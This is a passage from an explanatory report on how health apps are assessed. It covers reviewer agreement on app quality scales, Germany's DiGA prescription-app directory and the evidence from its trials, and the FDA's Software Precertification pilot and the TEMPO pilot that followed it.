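| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Apps that were medical devices | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Median AC1 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
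| Questions with good agreement (above 0.60) | 24 | 43 | 41 |
| Questions with moderate or good agreement | 44 | 61 | 55 |
| Questions with poor agreement | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Median assessor time per app | 10 h 34 min | 8 h 33 min | 8 h 46 min |

In the third round, reviewers reached at least moderate agreement on 55 of the 69 questions (80 percent). This is a respectable result for an unfinished handbook, but the improvement is hard to interpret. Most of it came between the first two rounds, and the first round covered only three apps. Reviewers had reached at least moderate agreement on more questions, 61, in the second round.

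Frey and colleagues suggest that the third round was harder partly because more of its apps were medical devices, which tend to be more complex. By the same reasoning, the second round was easier than the first, in which all three apps were medical devices. The better handbook and the assessors' growing experience probably helped, but the pilot doesn't show how much, because the apps changed too. To find out, new assessors would have to judge the same apps, some with the old handbook and some with the new one.

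The labels "moderate" and "good" also allow a lot of disagreement. The analysis of the third round covered 13 apps, because one organisation's answers for the 14th were missing. By the AC1 formula, agreement on a yes-or-no question could count as good even if the assessors disagreed about three of the 13 apps and said yes to all the others. With five disagreements, it would still count as moderate. In both cases, the assessors would never have agreed that an app failed. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

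Frey and colleagues write that their results compare favourably with earlier studies, including one by Powell and colleagues in which fewer than 15 percent of questions showed good agreement. But those studies used alpha or kappa rather than AC1. The ratings in the worked example show good agreement under AC1 but worse-than-chance agreement under alpha, so some of the apparent progress may come from the choice of statistic. Frey and colleagues could settle this by recalculating the pilot's results with alpha.

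The pilot also didn't calculate any grades. Disagreements between assessors on single questions might cancel out in the final grade, or they might turn a B into a D. Until someone compares the grades different assessors give the same app, the consistency of the badge is unknown. Inconsistent grades would matter most if developers could choose their assessor, which they couldn't in the pilot.

All the authors were involved in the project that supports the specification's adoption, and all but two worked for organisations that assess health technology. The developers who stayed to the end may also have had clearer documents than the 20 who dropped out, which would have made agreement easier. One of the five organisations left before the third round because its assessors changed jobs. *Integrating CEN ISO/TS 82304-2 in the Catalan Health App Assessment Framework* describes plans for a larger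 test of reliability alongside the first 50 to 100 labels.

### Trained reviewers and the Mobile App Rating Scale

The best results come from simpler assessments. The Mobile App Rating Scale has 23 items on subjects such as entertainment, navigation, graphics and quality of information. Reviewers score each item from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent). Stoyanov, Hides and colleagues developed the scale in Australia and tested it with two expert reviewers (*Mobile App Rating Scale*, 2015).

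The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, a statistic that treats ratings of 3 and 4 as closer than ratings of 1 and 5. In a trial on nine apps, it was 0.57. The reviewers then discussed their differences, and the researchers clarified several items. For instance, they defined "young people" as users aged 16 to 25 and specified when missing information should count as a flaw. On the next 50 apps, the correlation was 0.79. It was 0.80 for ratings of how engaging an app was but only 0.50 for ratings of how well it functioned.

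The figure of 0.79 is the reliability of the two reviewers' average score, which is more reliable than either score alone. A standard conversion puts the reliability of a single reviewer at about 0.65. A scheme that uses one assessor per product is therefore likely to be less consistent than the published figure would imply.

Terhorst, Philippi and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Mobile Application Rating Scale (MARS)*, found an even higher correlation, 0.816, when they pooled pairs of ratings for 793 apps from several reviews. However, their margin of error is so small that they almost certainly treated all 15,067 item ratings as separate cases. If so, reviewers could have raised the figure just by giving most apps high marks for working smoothly and low marks for being engaging, without agreeing on which apps were better.

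Reviewers without training have agreed less when using the same scale. In *Assessing the Quality of Mobile Health-Related Apps*, Miró and Llorens-Vernet (2021) had eight people, including engineers, health professionals and potential patients, rate four apps with it. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.29. The study also tested a newer guide with yes-or-no items, which reached 0.45. The gap between 0.29 and 0.79 does not measure the effect of training, because the two figures are different statistics from different apps.

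Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of apps as on the reviewers. In September 2026, Million, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Smartphone Apps for Preventing Adolescent Health Problems Among Health Care Professionals*, reported an intraclass correlation of 0.0003 for the French version of the scale, although the reviewers had attended two training sessions. *Quality Assessment of Smartphone Medication Management Apps in France* had reported 0.92 with the same version. The correlation depends on how much the apps differ compared with how much the reviewers differ. Million and colleagues had only a few apps, all of similar quality, so even small differences between reviewers could push the correlation towards zero. On average, their reviewers were 0.53 points apart on the five-point scale.

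Million and colleagues blame the low figure largely on this similarity, but the reviewers' scores suggest that they also had different standards. An experienced doctor and one of two trainee doctors scored each of the seven apps in the final selection, and the experienced doctor gave the higher score to six of them. With a pass mark of 3, three of the apps would have passed with one reviewer and failed with the other.

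### What helps reviewers agree

The clearest evidence that written guidance improves agreement comes from studies that measured the same reviewers before and after they received it. The original test of the Mobile App Rating Scale was one such study. *A systematic appraisal of the information, engagement, aesthetic and functional quality*, a review of nutrition apps for young people, was another. Its two reviewers agreed poorly on the first 13 apps. After they and a colleague wrote a scoring guide, they rated those apps again along with 11 new ones, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.92. Some of this improvement may reflect their discussions of the first 13 apps, so a result for the 11 new ones alone would be more convincing.

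Questions about facts also help reviewers agree, if they are precise. The question "Does the app have password protection?" confused Powell's reviewers. If they had been asked "Does the app ask for a password before it shows health data?", they would have known how to rate an app whose password protects only its social network. Frey and colleagues took this approach in their handbook, which splits questions into smaller requirements and lists the documents that count as proof.

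Agreement may also depend on the reviewers' expertise. In the study by Miró and Llorens-Vernet, the two engineers reached an alpha of 0.78 on the newer guide's security questions and the two health professionals reached 0.76, but the two clinical researchers reached only 0.18. With two people in each group and four apps, this is weak evidence, but it supports the decision of some organisations in the European pilot to give each part of the assessment to a different specialist.

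Assessors also agree more easily when they look at the same evidence. Powell's reviewers used their own phones over three months and may have seen different versions of an app, while the organisations in the European pilot worked from one set of documents.

Discussion can also produce a single verdict, but that verdict doesn't show that the assessors would have agreed independently. ORCHA could help readers judge this by publishing how often its first two reviewers disagree.

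### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Reliability means assessors give consistent answers, and validity means the answers measure what they are supposed to measure. Poor reliability limits validity. If a question has a right answer and two assessors disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The reviewers in the worked example disagreed about 10 of 100 apps, so at least 10 of their 200 answers were wrong. But good reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because both reviewers could also be wrong about the 90 apps they agreed on.

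Reviewers using the Mobile App Rating Scale can agree on a high score for an app with no evidence that it works. One item on the scale covers whether researchers have tested the app in a published study. Reviewers mark this item "not applicable" when there is no study, and the score is an average of the remaining items, so an untested app loses no points. Stoyanov and colleagues had no usable data for the item and left it out of their calculations. In the much larger collection that Terhorst and colleagues examined, reviewers rated 94.8 percent of 1,299 apps as not evidence-based.

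The scale also records technical features such as password protection but doesn't count them in the score, which may partly explain its good reliability. The European specification includes difficult questions about health risks and data security, on which assessors are more likely to disagree. A scheme could raise its agreement figures by dropping such questions, but users would then learn less from the badge.

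Terhorst and colleagues tested one kind of validity by comparing the scale with Enlight, another expert rating tool, on 120 apps. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.91, which shows that the two tools measure much the same thing. But experts fill in both, and both give higher scores for good design, so the correlation can't show that highly rated apps improve anyone's health.

A stronger test would compare the ratings with something the reviewers didn't judge, such as the data an app actually sends (for security) or how long people keep using it (for engagement). Terhorst and colleagues cite a study in which Enlight's ratings of engagement and persuasiveness were associated with whether people kept using a program. They knew of no such study for the Mobile App Rating Scale. Continued use is still an incomplete measure, because people can use an app for months without getting healthier.

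## Germany's prescription apps: a listing that depends on trial evidence

In Germany, a doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe an app and the patient's health insurer pays for it. These apps are called DiGA, short for *digitale Gesundheitsanwendung* (digital health application). To keep its app in the official DiGA directory, the manufacturer must show in a study that the app helps patients. Neither the NHS libraries nor the private seals required this. By the end of 2025, 74 apps had entered the directory and 16 had lost their place. Reviewers have examined the trials behind many of the apps that stayed and found weaknesses in all of them.

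### From application to listing

Germany created the scheme by law in 2019, and the first apps entered the directory in autumn 2020. The assessor is the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), a public regulator. Only software that already has a CE mark as a medical device can apply. The procedure is set out in BfArM's *What is a Digital Health Application (DiGA)?* and in an annual report by the national association of statutory health insurers, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026):

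1. The manufacturer applies for permanent or provisional listing.
2. BfArM has three months from receiving a complete application to examine it. It looks at the manufacturer's statements about data protection, usability and data exchange, and at the evidence of a "positive healthcare effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage their illness and treatment.
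3. If the evidence is sufficient, BfArM lists the app permanently. If it is only promising, BfArM can list the app provisionally, unless the app is in the higher risk class IIb.
4. The manufacturer of a provisional app has 12 months to prove the effect. BfArM can extend this to 24 months.
5. BfArM then makes the listing permanent or removes the app.

To get a provisional listing, an app's manufacturer must submit early data and a plan for the study on which a permanent listing depends. According to a presentation by the medical technology association BVMed (2026), the study must take place in Germany, appear in a public register and involve an independent scientific institute.

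Insurers pay from the first day. The manufacturer sets the price for the first 12 months, and a negotiated price applies from month 13. But negotiations can't start until the trial period is over, so insurers keep paying the manufacturer's price and claim back the difference later. If an app fails, the price from month 13 is usually set at zero, so the manufacturer has to repay what it received from that month on but keeps what it earned in the first year.

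Fewer than one in three of the applications BfArM has finished processing led to a listing. It had received 240 by 3 December 2025 and was still processing 12. Of the other 228, 73 led to a listing, BfArM refused 28 and manufacturers withdrew 127. Some manufacturers presumably applied more than once, so these may not be 228 different apps. TRUSTe, by contrast, said it turned away 12 percent of applicants. BfArM doesn't name the apps that failed, so researchers can't compare them with the listed ones to check whether it picked the better apps.

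### What happened to the 74 apps

| Route | Apps at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |
| Provisional, still on trial | 10 |
| **Total** | **74** |

The insurers and the manufacturers agree on what happened to these apps, but the insurers want to abolish provisional listing and the manufacturers want to keep it. Each side cites a correct figure that helps its case. GKV-Spitzenverband, for the insurers, stresses that only 14 of the 74 apps, or 19 percent, had proof of benefit when they were first listed. Meskendahl and Bachmann, in *DiGA-Report 2025*, published by the digital health industry association SVDGV, stress that 34 of the 50 provisional apps whose trial period had ended, or nearly 70 percent, became permanent. Of the 64 apps that had received a final verdict, 48, or 75 percent, had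 satisfied BfArM.

The trial phase lasted 20 months on average, although Meskendahl and Bachmann call it a "one year trial phase". Of the 34 apps that gained a permanent listing, only four took 12 months or less, and 17 took 24 months or longer.

About a fifth of the 34 became permanent with a narrower scope than they started with. This used to be more common. In an earlier report to the Bundestag, the German parliament, the insurers counted 14 apps that had become permanent in their second year on trial, and BfArM had accepted the benefit of half of them for only part of their original use. Those seven apps already make up about a fifth of 34, so BfArM seems to have narrowed few if any listings since. Manufacturers may have learned to apply only for uses they could prove, or BfArM may have become more lenient.

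### Why 16 apps lost their listing

GKV-Spitzenverband states that all 16 removed apps failed to prove a benefit. The reasons in BfArM's directory are more varied. *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons for the 11 removals up to June 2025: six apps had no evidence of a positive effect, one manufacturer could not complete its study, and four apps left at the manufacturer's request. BVMed asked GKV-Spitzenverband to delete or reword its sentence about the 16 apps before publication, but GKV-Spitzenverband kept it.

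The manufacturers of the 16 removed apps hadn't proved that their apps worked, but that doesn't mean all 16 were tested and found useless. A manufacturer may withdraw an app because the trial is going badly, because money has run out, or because it can't recruit enough patients. BVMed points out that doctors and therapists are often too busy to serve as trial centres. Two of the 16 apps, Mika and My Dose Coach, left within their first 12 months, before the normal deadline. Failed trials aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which of the removed apps were ineffective and which were never properly tested.

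If provisional listing is meant to admit apps to a trial, some of them should fail and be removed. It would look suspicious if all 50 had passed, much as it does that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years. The first NHS library removed apps after outsiders complained about them, and the NHS eventually closed both of its libraries. BfArM removes an app when the evidence doesn't arrive, even if nobody has complained.

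If provisional listing is a recommendation, however, almost a third of the recommendations were premature. Patients have some reason to see it as a recommendation, because doctors prescribe provisional and permanent apps on the same terms. GKV-Spitzenverband also reports that some manufacturers advertise provisional apps as clinically proven before BfArM has decided. The removed apps account for an estimated 19,000 or so prescriptions, based on dividing what insurers spent on each app in its first year by its price. That is a small part of the 1.6 million prescriptions that patients had activated by the end of 2025, but the patients who were prescribed the removed apps may have tried an ineffective app instead of something better.

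All 16 apps were still provisional when they were removed. No permanently listed app had lost its listing by the end of 2025, so BfArM's willingness to remove apps has been tested only at the end of the trial period.

### Apps that outlasted the deadline

Two apps exceeded the 24-month maximum trial period before their listings became permanent. Novego's anxiety programme took 25 months. Levidex, a programme for people with multiple sclerosis, took 29 months and was the most expensive DiGA, at €2,077.40. A draft of the insurers' report said that Levidex's trial period had been extended "without further justification". BVMed objected that manufacturers must give reasons for an extension and BfArM must approve it, and the phrase doesn't appear in the published version. But the rule BVMed cites covers extensions only up to 24 months, so it doesn't explain Levidex's last five months.

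The negotiated price of levidex is €247.81, which covers 90 days according to the insurers' published report. A full year at that rate would cost about €1,000, roughly half the old price, which the insurers described in their draft as the cost of a one-year licence. They present the cut as 88 percent, which exaggerates the saving because it compares the price of 90 days with the price of a year.

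The longest case is sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine. BfArM listed it provisionally in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because it judged that the manufacturer hadn't shown a positive effect. The manufacturer sued, and a judge ordered BfArM to relist the app while the case continued. Insurers therefore paid €690 per prescription for more than three years. The manufacturer entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and a higher court's decision led BfArM to remove the app again on 22 January 2026. The insurers may be owed more than €10 million and don't expect to get it back. In the table above, sinCephalea is one of the ten apps "still on trial", although BfArM had already rejected it once.

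Insurers spent €7.5 million on since-removed apps during the apps' first year of listing, and they can't reclaim that money. Their claims of more than €25 million for later months are at risk, and nine DiGA manufacturers had declared themselves insolvent by the end of 2025. The insurers also say they subsidized the industry by €119 million, the amount by which manufacturers' prices exceeded the average negotiated price. That figure is too high, because €63 million of it is in principle repayable. BVMed complains that the insurers never compare such sums with their total spending. Insurers spent a little over €170 million on DiGA in 2025, about 0.06 percent of the €279 billion that statutory health insurance cost in 2023. The scheme is cheap by that standard, but that doesn't justify paying for an app after the regulator has rejected it.

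### The trials behind permanent listing

Whether the 48 permanent apps deserved to stay depends on the evidence from their trials, not on how many apps were removed. Sippli and colleagues looked for the studies behind all 33 apps that were permanent in March 2024 and found 23 studies of 21 apps. The manufacturers of the other 12 still had time to publish, because they are allowed 12 months to do so.

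All 23 trials were randomised, meaning that chance decided who got the app. This exceeds the minimum requirement, since BfArM also accepts weaker comparisons. The trials had between 56 and 1,245 participants, and all found a statistically significant benefit. This is unsurprising, because an app is permanently listed only if its trial succeeds, so the sample excluded failed trials.

Sippli and colleagues then applied RoB 2, a standard tool for judging how far a trial's design could have distorted its result. Reviewers rate five possible sources of bias, and a high rating for any one of them makes the overall risk high. All 23 trials got a high overall rating. Four of them show how much the trials differed:

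| App and condition | Participants | Left early (app group / control group) | Result compared with control group | Sources of bias rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deprexis, depression | 1,013 | 22% / 21% | Fewer symptoms (d = 0.39) | Self-reported outcome |
| Kranus Edera, erectile dysfunction | 241 | 4% / 1% | Better function (d = 1.36) | Self-reported outcome |
| Oviva Direkt, obesity | 168 | 25% / 10% | 2.9 kg more weight lost | Departures from planned treatment, missing data, selective reporting |
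| NichtraucherHelden, smoking | 661 | 54% / 32% | 20.2% not smoking, against 10.5% | Randomisation, missing data, self-reported outcome, selective reporting |

The figure d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The most common problem is that participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Someone given a new app for depression may feel hopeful and report fewer symptoms, while someone on a waiting list may be disappointed and report more. The trial would then show a benefit even if the app did nothing. In most of the trials, the control group received its usual care and got the app later, so the results also can't show whether an app works better than, say, a self-help book.

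Missing data is the other main problem. On average, 21.7 percent of participants left the app groups before the main measurement, compared with 11.8 percent in the control groups. If the people who left were those the app didn't help, the remaining participants would look healthier than the full group. In the smoking trial, more than half of the app group left early, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about them.

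The smallest trial, with 56 insomnia patients, reported the largest effect (d = 1.79), while the deprexis trial, with more than a thousand participants, found a fairly small one. The trials covered different conditions, so this may be a coincidence, but the same pattern would appear if small trials tend to overstate benefits. Eight of the 23 trials had no follow-up after the main measurement, and the average programme lasted less than four months, which is a short test for a listing with no end date.

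Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. Kolominsky-Rabas and Dietzel (2025), in *PD19 Next Generation Methods*, rated the trials of six permanently listed apps and found a high risk of bias in all of them. Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)*, surveyed 16 publications and found that they repeatedly reported the same weaknesses. These reviews cover many of the same trials, so they are not independent confirmations. Sippli and colleagues also note that two earlier reviews gave the same trials different ratings for several sources of bias, so trial reviewers seem to have some of the same trouble agreeing as app reviewers.

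### How the industry and BfArM replied

Meskendahl and Bachmann argue that RoB 2, a tool developed for drug trials, is unfair to apps. A drug trial can give the control group a dummy pill, but a dummy app would either be simple enough for people to recognise or contain exercises that helped them. Also, only the patient can report pain and quality of life. On this view, almost any DiGA trial will get a high risk-of-bias rating, however carefully it is run.

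This is a fair point, and Sippli and colleagues themselves question whether the tool should always treat self-reported outcomes as a source of bias. But by their ratings, 17 of the 23 trials would still have a high risk of bias if one ignored self-reporting, mostly because of missing data. The other six include the trials of deprexis and Kranus Edera in the table. Dummy apps may also be possible, and some of the literature that Zapp and colleagues surveyed recommends them.

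Meskendahl and Bachmann reply to the criticism about missing data that BfArM sees far more than the published articles contain. It requires manufacturers to analyse everyone who was assigned to a group, to fill gaps with cautious assumptions and to repeat the analysis with different ones. The reports often run to more than 100 pages. If they are right, some trials may be better than they look in print. But outsiders can't check this, because BfArM doesn't publish its evaluations of the trials. Publishing the full reports would settle much of the argument.

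BfArM's president, Karl Broich, replied to Sippli and colleagues in a foreword to the same industry report. He wrote that their findings don't diminish the importance of digital therapies, but accepted that the quality and comparability of the evidence need to improve, as does long-term follow-up.

In the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's *Hohe Preise trotz mangelhaft nachgewiesener Wirksamkeit* (2025), Peter Kolominsky-Rabas goes further and asks whether people who pay for statutory insurance should spend a lot of money on apps that don't work well enough. However, a high risk of bias means that a trial may have overstated an app's benefit, not that the app had none. Oviva's result is hard to attribute to participants' wishful reporting, because the study team weighed them. Even the weaker trials are better evidence than most apps in the first NHS library had. The DiGA directory has clearly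 raised the standard of proof for health apps, but its apps probably help patients less than the published figures suggest.

### Security flaws and the new certificate

The trial requirement did not prevent data security flaws in listed apps. Shortly after the scheme began, independent researchers found a flaw in velibra, an anxiety programme. In April 2022, the security research group Zerforschung reported flaws in two more listed products: Novego's depression programme and Cankado, an app for people with breast cancer.

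Novego let users download their own data through a link that ended in a short user number. Anyone who changed the number in the web address could download another user's file, which included that person's email address, gender, treatment programme and answers to self-assessment tests.

A partly redacted official timeline, FragDenStaat's *Ablauf der Adressierung der DiGA-Schwachstelle bzgl. Datensicherheit*, shows how BfArM handled one of these reports. Zerforschung reported the flaw on 14 April. BfArM asked the manufacturer for an explanation on 19 April, the first working day after the Easter weekend, and the manufacturer closed the gap the next day. The manufacturer hadn't seen Zerforschung's own message because its email system had marked it as spam. BfArM responded quickly, but outsiders had found the flaw, as they had at Happtique and the NHS.

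The probable reason is again that BfArM's evaluation is document-based, as Zapp and colleagues describe it. Cankado later lost its listing, but for a different reason. KVN (2024), an association of doctors in Lower Saxony, told its members that Cankado's studies hadn't shown a sufficient benefit.

The rules became stricter in January 2025, when manufacturers began to need a security certificate under a technical guideline of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Meskendahl and Bachmann say that manufacturers already had to show a certified security management system and commission yearly attempts to break into their products. They complain that the new certificate lengthens the application process from three months to at least nine and requires apps to log patients out after a short period of inactivity. These logouts could be an obstacle for someone with a cognitive impairment.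 The BSI has agreed to some changes. For example, it intends to certify a company's process for releasing updates instead of each update. This would save a lot of work, but the certificate would provide less assurance about the version on a patient's phone.

### Outcome monitoring from 2026

Until 2026, manufacturers of permanent apps didn't have to report regularly on how patients got on with them. New rules, in force since 1 February 2026, require them to collect such data, an idea that American regulators had also included in their pilot scheme for health software. According to the law firm Covington (2026), manufacturers must report three things for each quarter:

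- how long and how often patients use the app, and how many stop using it
- how satisfied patients are
- how patients rate their own health

Patients can decline to answer the questions about satisfaction and health. BfArM will check whether the figures are plausible and publish them in the directory once an app has data on at least 200 users in a quarter. The results will also affect prices, because the law now ties at least 20 percent of what insurers pay for each DiGA to its performance.

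Insurers and manufacturers disagree on most things, but both object to the plan. GKV-Spitzenverband calls it disproportionate bureaucracy that will produce no new knowledge. It also points out that the rule on performance-based pay applied from 1 January 2026, but the first data are not due until 15 April 2027. Meskendahl and Bachmann add that minutes of use are a poor measure of whether an app works, that repeated questionnaires could disturb vulnerable patients, and that BfArM's staff are needed for new applications.

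The monitoring has no control group, so it can't show whether an app made people healthier or they would have recovered anyway. Voluntary questionnaires will probably overrepresent satisfied patients, since people who have given up on an app have little reason to fill one in. Low use, such as a few minutes a week, can also mean that an app has already helped.

But doctors could still learn something from the usage data, which cover everyone who activates an app, including those who abandon it after two days. The trials lost track of many such people. If 70 percent of patients stop using an app within a week, doctors would want to know that before prescribing it, whatever its trial found. Both sides' agreement that nobody will learn anything isn't neutral evidence, because they would have to do the extra work and build the results into their price negotiations.

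## The FDA Pre-Cert pilot: certifying the developer instead of the product

Germany's regulator judges one app at a time. Between 2017 and 2022, the US FDA explored assessing software companies instead and then letting their products reach patients with less review, or none. It called the plan Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert. The FDA never precertified a company, and it ended the pilot after concluding that it would need a new law. It also found that assessing the company often couldn't replace checking the product.

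### The case for and against certifying a company

In its working model, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA argued that hardware makers change their devices every few months to years, while software developers change their products every few weeks to months. A certificate for one version, like those Happtique issued, therefore soon goes out of date, while a certificate for the company would also cover later versions.

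Certifying the company could also avoid repeated work. Before a medical device goes on sale, the FDA reviews documents about how the company writes and tests software, and these may be much the same for all its products. Assessing the company can also show how quickly it fixes faults, which a test of one version can't.

The main argument against certifying developers is that good companies sometimes make bad products. A company with nine sound apps and one that miscalculates insulin doses may deserve a high rating, but all ten apps then get the lighter review. A company with an excellent record in sleep apps may know little about heart disease. These problems apply to any certificate for an organisation, including those under ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI.

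The FDA recognised that large companies vary internally, so it planned to certify business units. But each company would have defined its own unit, so it could have chosen its best team for certification.

### How a company would have qualified

The pilot had nine participants, including Apple, Samsung, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson and Roche, according to *FDA's Special Treatment Of Big Tech Faces Mounting Scrutiny*, a news article republished by the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund. The FDA limited the pilot to nine because a paperwork law requires federal agencies to get special approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

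The FDA planned to judge companies on five "excellence principles": product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture", which meant looking for problems and learning from them. Under the FDA's working model, a company would choose its own measures and targets to show that it met these principles. One example of a measure was the number of bugs that return after an update, which is relevant to safety. Another was the ratio of positive to negative comments about a new feature, which is much less relevant because people can like an app that gives them bad medical advice.

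FDA staff would spend two to five days with the company, interview its employees and look at a sample of its products. The FDA called this an "excellence appraisal" and said it was not meant to be an audit.

There were to be two levels of precertification. Both required excellence in all five principles, but Level 2 also required a proven record of delivering and maintaining products. The working model set no score that a company had to reach. The FDA proposed the following rules for its products:

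| What the software does | New product | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats a critical condition | Lighter review | Lighter review |
| Diagnoses or treats a serious condition, or guides care for a critical one | Lighter review | Level 1: lighter review; Level 2: no review |
| Diagnoses or treats a non-serious condition, guides care for a serious one, or informs care for a critical one | Level 1: lighter review; Level 2: no review | No review |
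| Guides care for a non-serious condition, or informs care for a serious or non-serious one | No review | No review |

Minor changes would not have needed review. "Guiding care" included spotting early signs of disease, so a Level 2 company could have released a new app that looked for early signs of a serious disease without the FDA reviewing the app.

### Lighter review and monitoring after release

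In the lighter review, the FDA still planned to examine the product's clinical data, test results, hazards, security and instructions, and to see a demonstration. It would have dropped documents about the company's general development process, which the appraisal would already have covered.

After release, the company would have monitored health outcomes, how people used the product, and how accurately, reliably and securely it worked. The company would have proposed which data to collect, and the FDA would have had to agree. The FDA planned to look mainly at trends and summaries rather than raw data, but companies would still have had to report harm to patients under existing rules.

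Monitoring can find problems that no review before release could catch. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a wearable sensor made by another company changes how often it takes readings, and a medical app that relies on it becomes less accurate. The app's maker notices more complaints, traces the cause and adjusts the app. The FDA can then warn other companies that use the same sensor.

The drawback is that people use the product before anyone finds the problem. If an app harms one in 1,000 users and 50,000 people install it before the first quarterly summary, it will have harmed about 50 of them by then. Reports of individual injuries might alert the FDA sooner, but only if someone connects the injuries to the app.

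Monitoring may also miss faults altogether. Another of the FDA's examples was software that looks for disease in medical images. The company compares the software's findings with the radiologist's and investigates when the software raises too many false alarms. This check can't reveal disease that both the software and the radiologist missed.

A product's health benefits are even harder to monitor. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that companies had plenty of measures of usability and performance, but measures of health benefits were harder to find. Germany's outcome monitoring has a similar weakness, but German manufacturers must also run a study.

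### What the FDA tested

The FDA first tried the idea on applications it had already reviewed. Its staff wrote a mock appraisal summary, based on visits to the pilot companies and public comments, and combined it with the parts of each old application that the lighter review would require. Reviewers then judged whether this was enough information to make a decision. The agency reported in a mid-2019 update that the reviewers generally thought it was.

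That was weak evidence, because the summary did not describe an actual appraisal of the company behind each product. The FDA also sounded less positive about this test in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). It said that reviewers needed either a brief statement that the company was precertified or a detailed account of the appraisal, and that summaries in between "prompted more questions than they answered".

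The second test used new applications and real appraisals. The FDA's test plan, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), said a separate team would receive only the material for the lighter review but could ask for withheld parts of the full application. The FDA would then compare the result with its normal review, which alone decided whether the product could go on sale. By 2020, the FDA had found that the withheld information the team needed to match a normal review varied, and it was still investigating why.

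The appraisals proved practical. Each took at least five specialists three or four days, or at least 15 to 20 person-days per company, not counting preparation. The FDA later found that it could do much of the work remotely, although in-person visits went into considerably more depth.

In its final report, the FDA did not give the number of products tested and said only that "few devices" had been available. One reason was that it had allowed formal use of the new approach only in the De Novo process, its route for new types of low- and moderate-risk devices.

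Even with more products, these tests could not have shown that well-run companies make safer software. The tests compared two ways of reaching a decision, and both could approve the same unsafe product. Under the test plan, the FDA would also consider the model confirmed once it stayed the same over several applications, but a bad method can stay the same too.

A better test would have scored many companies, followed their products for several years and counted the serious faults. Nine companies would have been too few, because the correlation between scores and faults would have to be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant.

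### The senators' objections and the FDA's replies

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith first wrote to the FDA in October 2018 to ask whether the pilot was legal. The FDA had just cleared a heart sensor in a smartwatch made by Apple, one of the pilot companies, according to *Senate Democrats question if FDA’s digital health pre-certification will ‘compromise public safety’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Apple wasn't precertified, but the senators also asked how the FDA would handle such products in future.

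The FDA replied in June 2019 that the programme was critical for smart regulation of new digital technologies. The senators wrote again that October. According to MedTech Dive, they doubted that appraisals could ensure public safety, that the De Novo process was a proper legal basis and that the data collected after release would be effective.

The FDA had already addressed some of these concerns in its working model. Products from precertified companies would have to meet the same legal standard of safety and effectiveness as any others, and a company could face a new appraisal after a merger, a move into a new area of medicine or repeated safety problems. But these answers hold only if an appraisal can tell good companies from bad ones, which was in dispute.

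The FDA's final report largely supports the critics' view that the appraisals were vague. The FDA acknowledged that its early appraisals had no preset criteria and that their results were too unspecific for regulatory decisions. It had collected more than 250 measures from companies and other sources, but many overlapped because companies used different terms and formulas. The FDA explained that it had not wanted to restrict the design too early. That is a reasonable way to begin a pilot, but it left no common score to compare with the safety of products.

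The FDA also had no way to make appraisals consistent. Its reports describe no test in which two teams separately appraised the same company, as pairs of assessors did with apps in the European pilot. In 2022 the FDA recommended specially trained teams and standardised data.

The critics were right about voluntary data as well. The FDA couldn't require participants to share more than existing law did. By the agency's account, participants volunteered a lot of additional information, but it was hard to combine across companies. A company with something to hide would probably be less forthcoming, especially if its precertification were at stake.

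Critics also complained about secrecy and favouritism. The FDA planned to keep companies' performance reports confidential as far as the law allowed, so outsiders could not have checked whether a company deserved its status, though it intended to publish a description of each product, including its risks and performance. Medtech Insight's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* (2019) reported a critic's concern that the programme might give certain companies an unfair advantage. The FDA wanted companies of any size to join, and Level 1 was open to those that had never sold a medical device, but the biggest privileges would have gone to companies with a long record.

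### Why the FDA ended the pilot

In September 2022, the FDA concluded that the plan was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". A large part of the problem was the De Novo process, in which the FDA approves a new type of device and sets rules that also apply to later devices of the same type. If it had approved a pilot company's product this way and made an appraisal part of the rules, competitors outside the pilot would have needed an appraisal too.

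This was foreseeable. The FDA had written in 2019 that the full programme might require a new law, and RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned the agency early on and felt vindicated.

A new law would not have been enough, because the FDA also found that company appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even among low-risk devices, it needed more work to identify those for which an appraisal alone would be enough. These findings undermine the "no review" entries in the table above, whatever the law allows. The FDA still thought that appraisals could shorten reviews by covering a company's general development process once for all its products.

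The final report makes an important finding, that there is a limit to what appraisals can replace. Derek Jones was therefore too harsh when he complained to a system safety mailing list, in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program* (2022), that the report seemed to be free of any "key findings". But the finding rests on the FDA's experience and judgement, and the report contains no figures on how often an appraisal would have missed a dangerous product.

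### The TEMPO pilot of 2026

The FDA has since returned to one part of the idea in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, or TEMPO. In July 2026, it announced the first participating manufacturer, Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors (FDA, 2026). Selected devices will be exempt from certain requirements before release while their manufacturers collect data on their use through Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans (Reuter, 2026).

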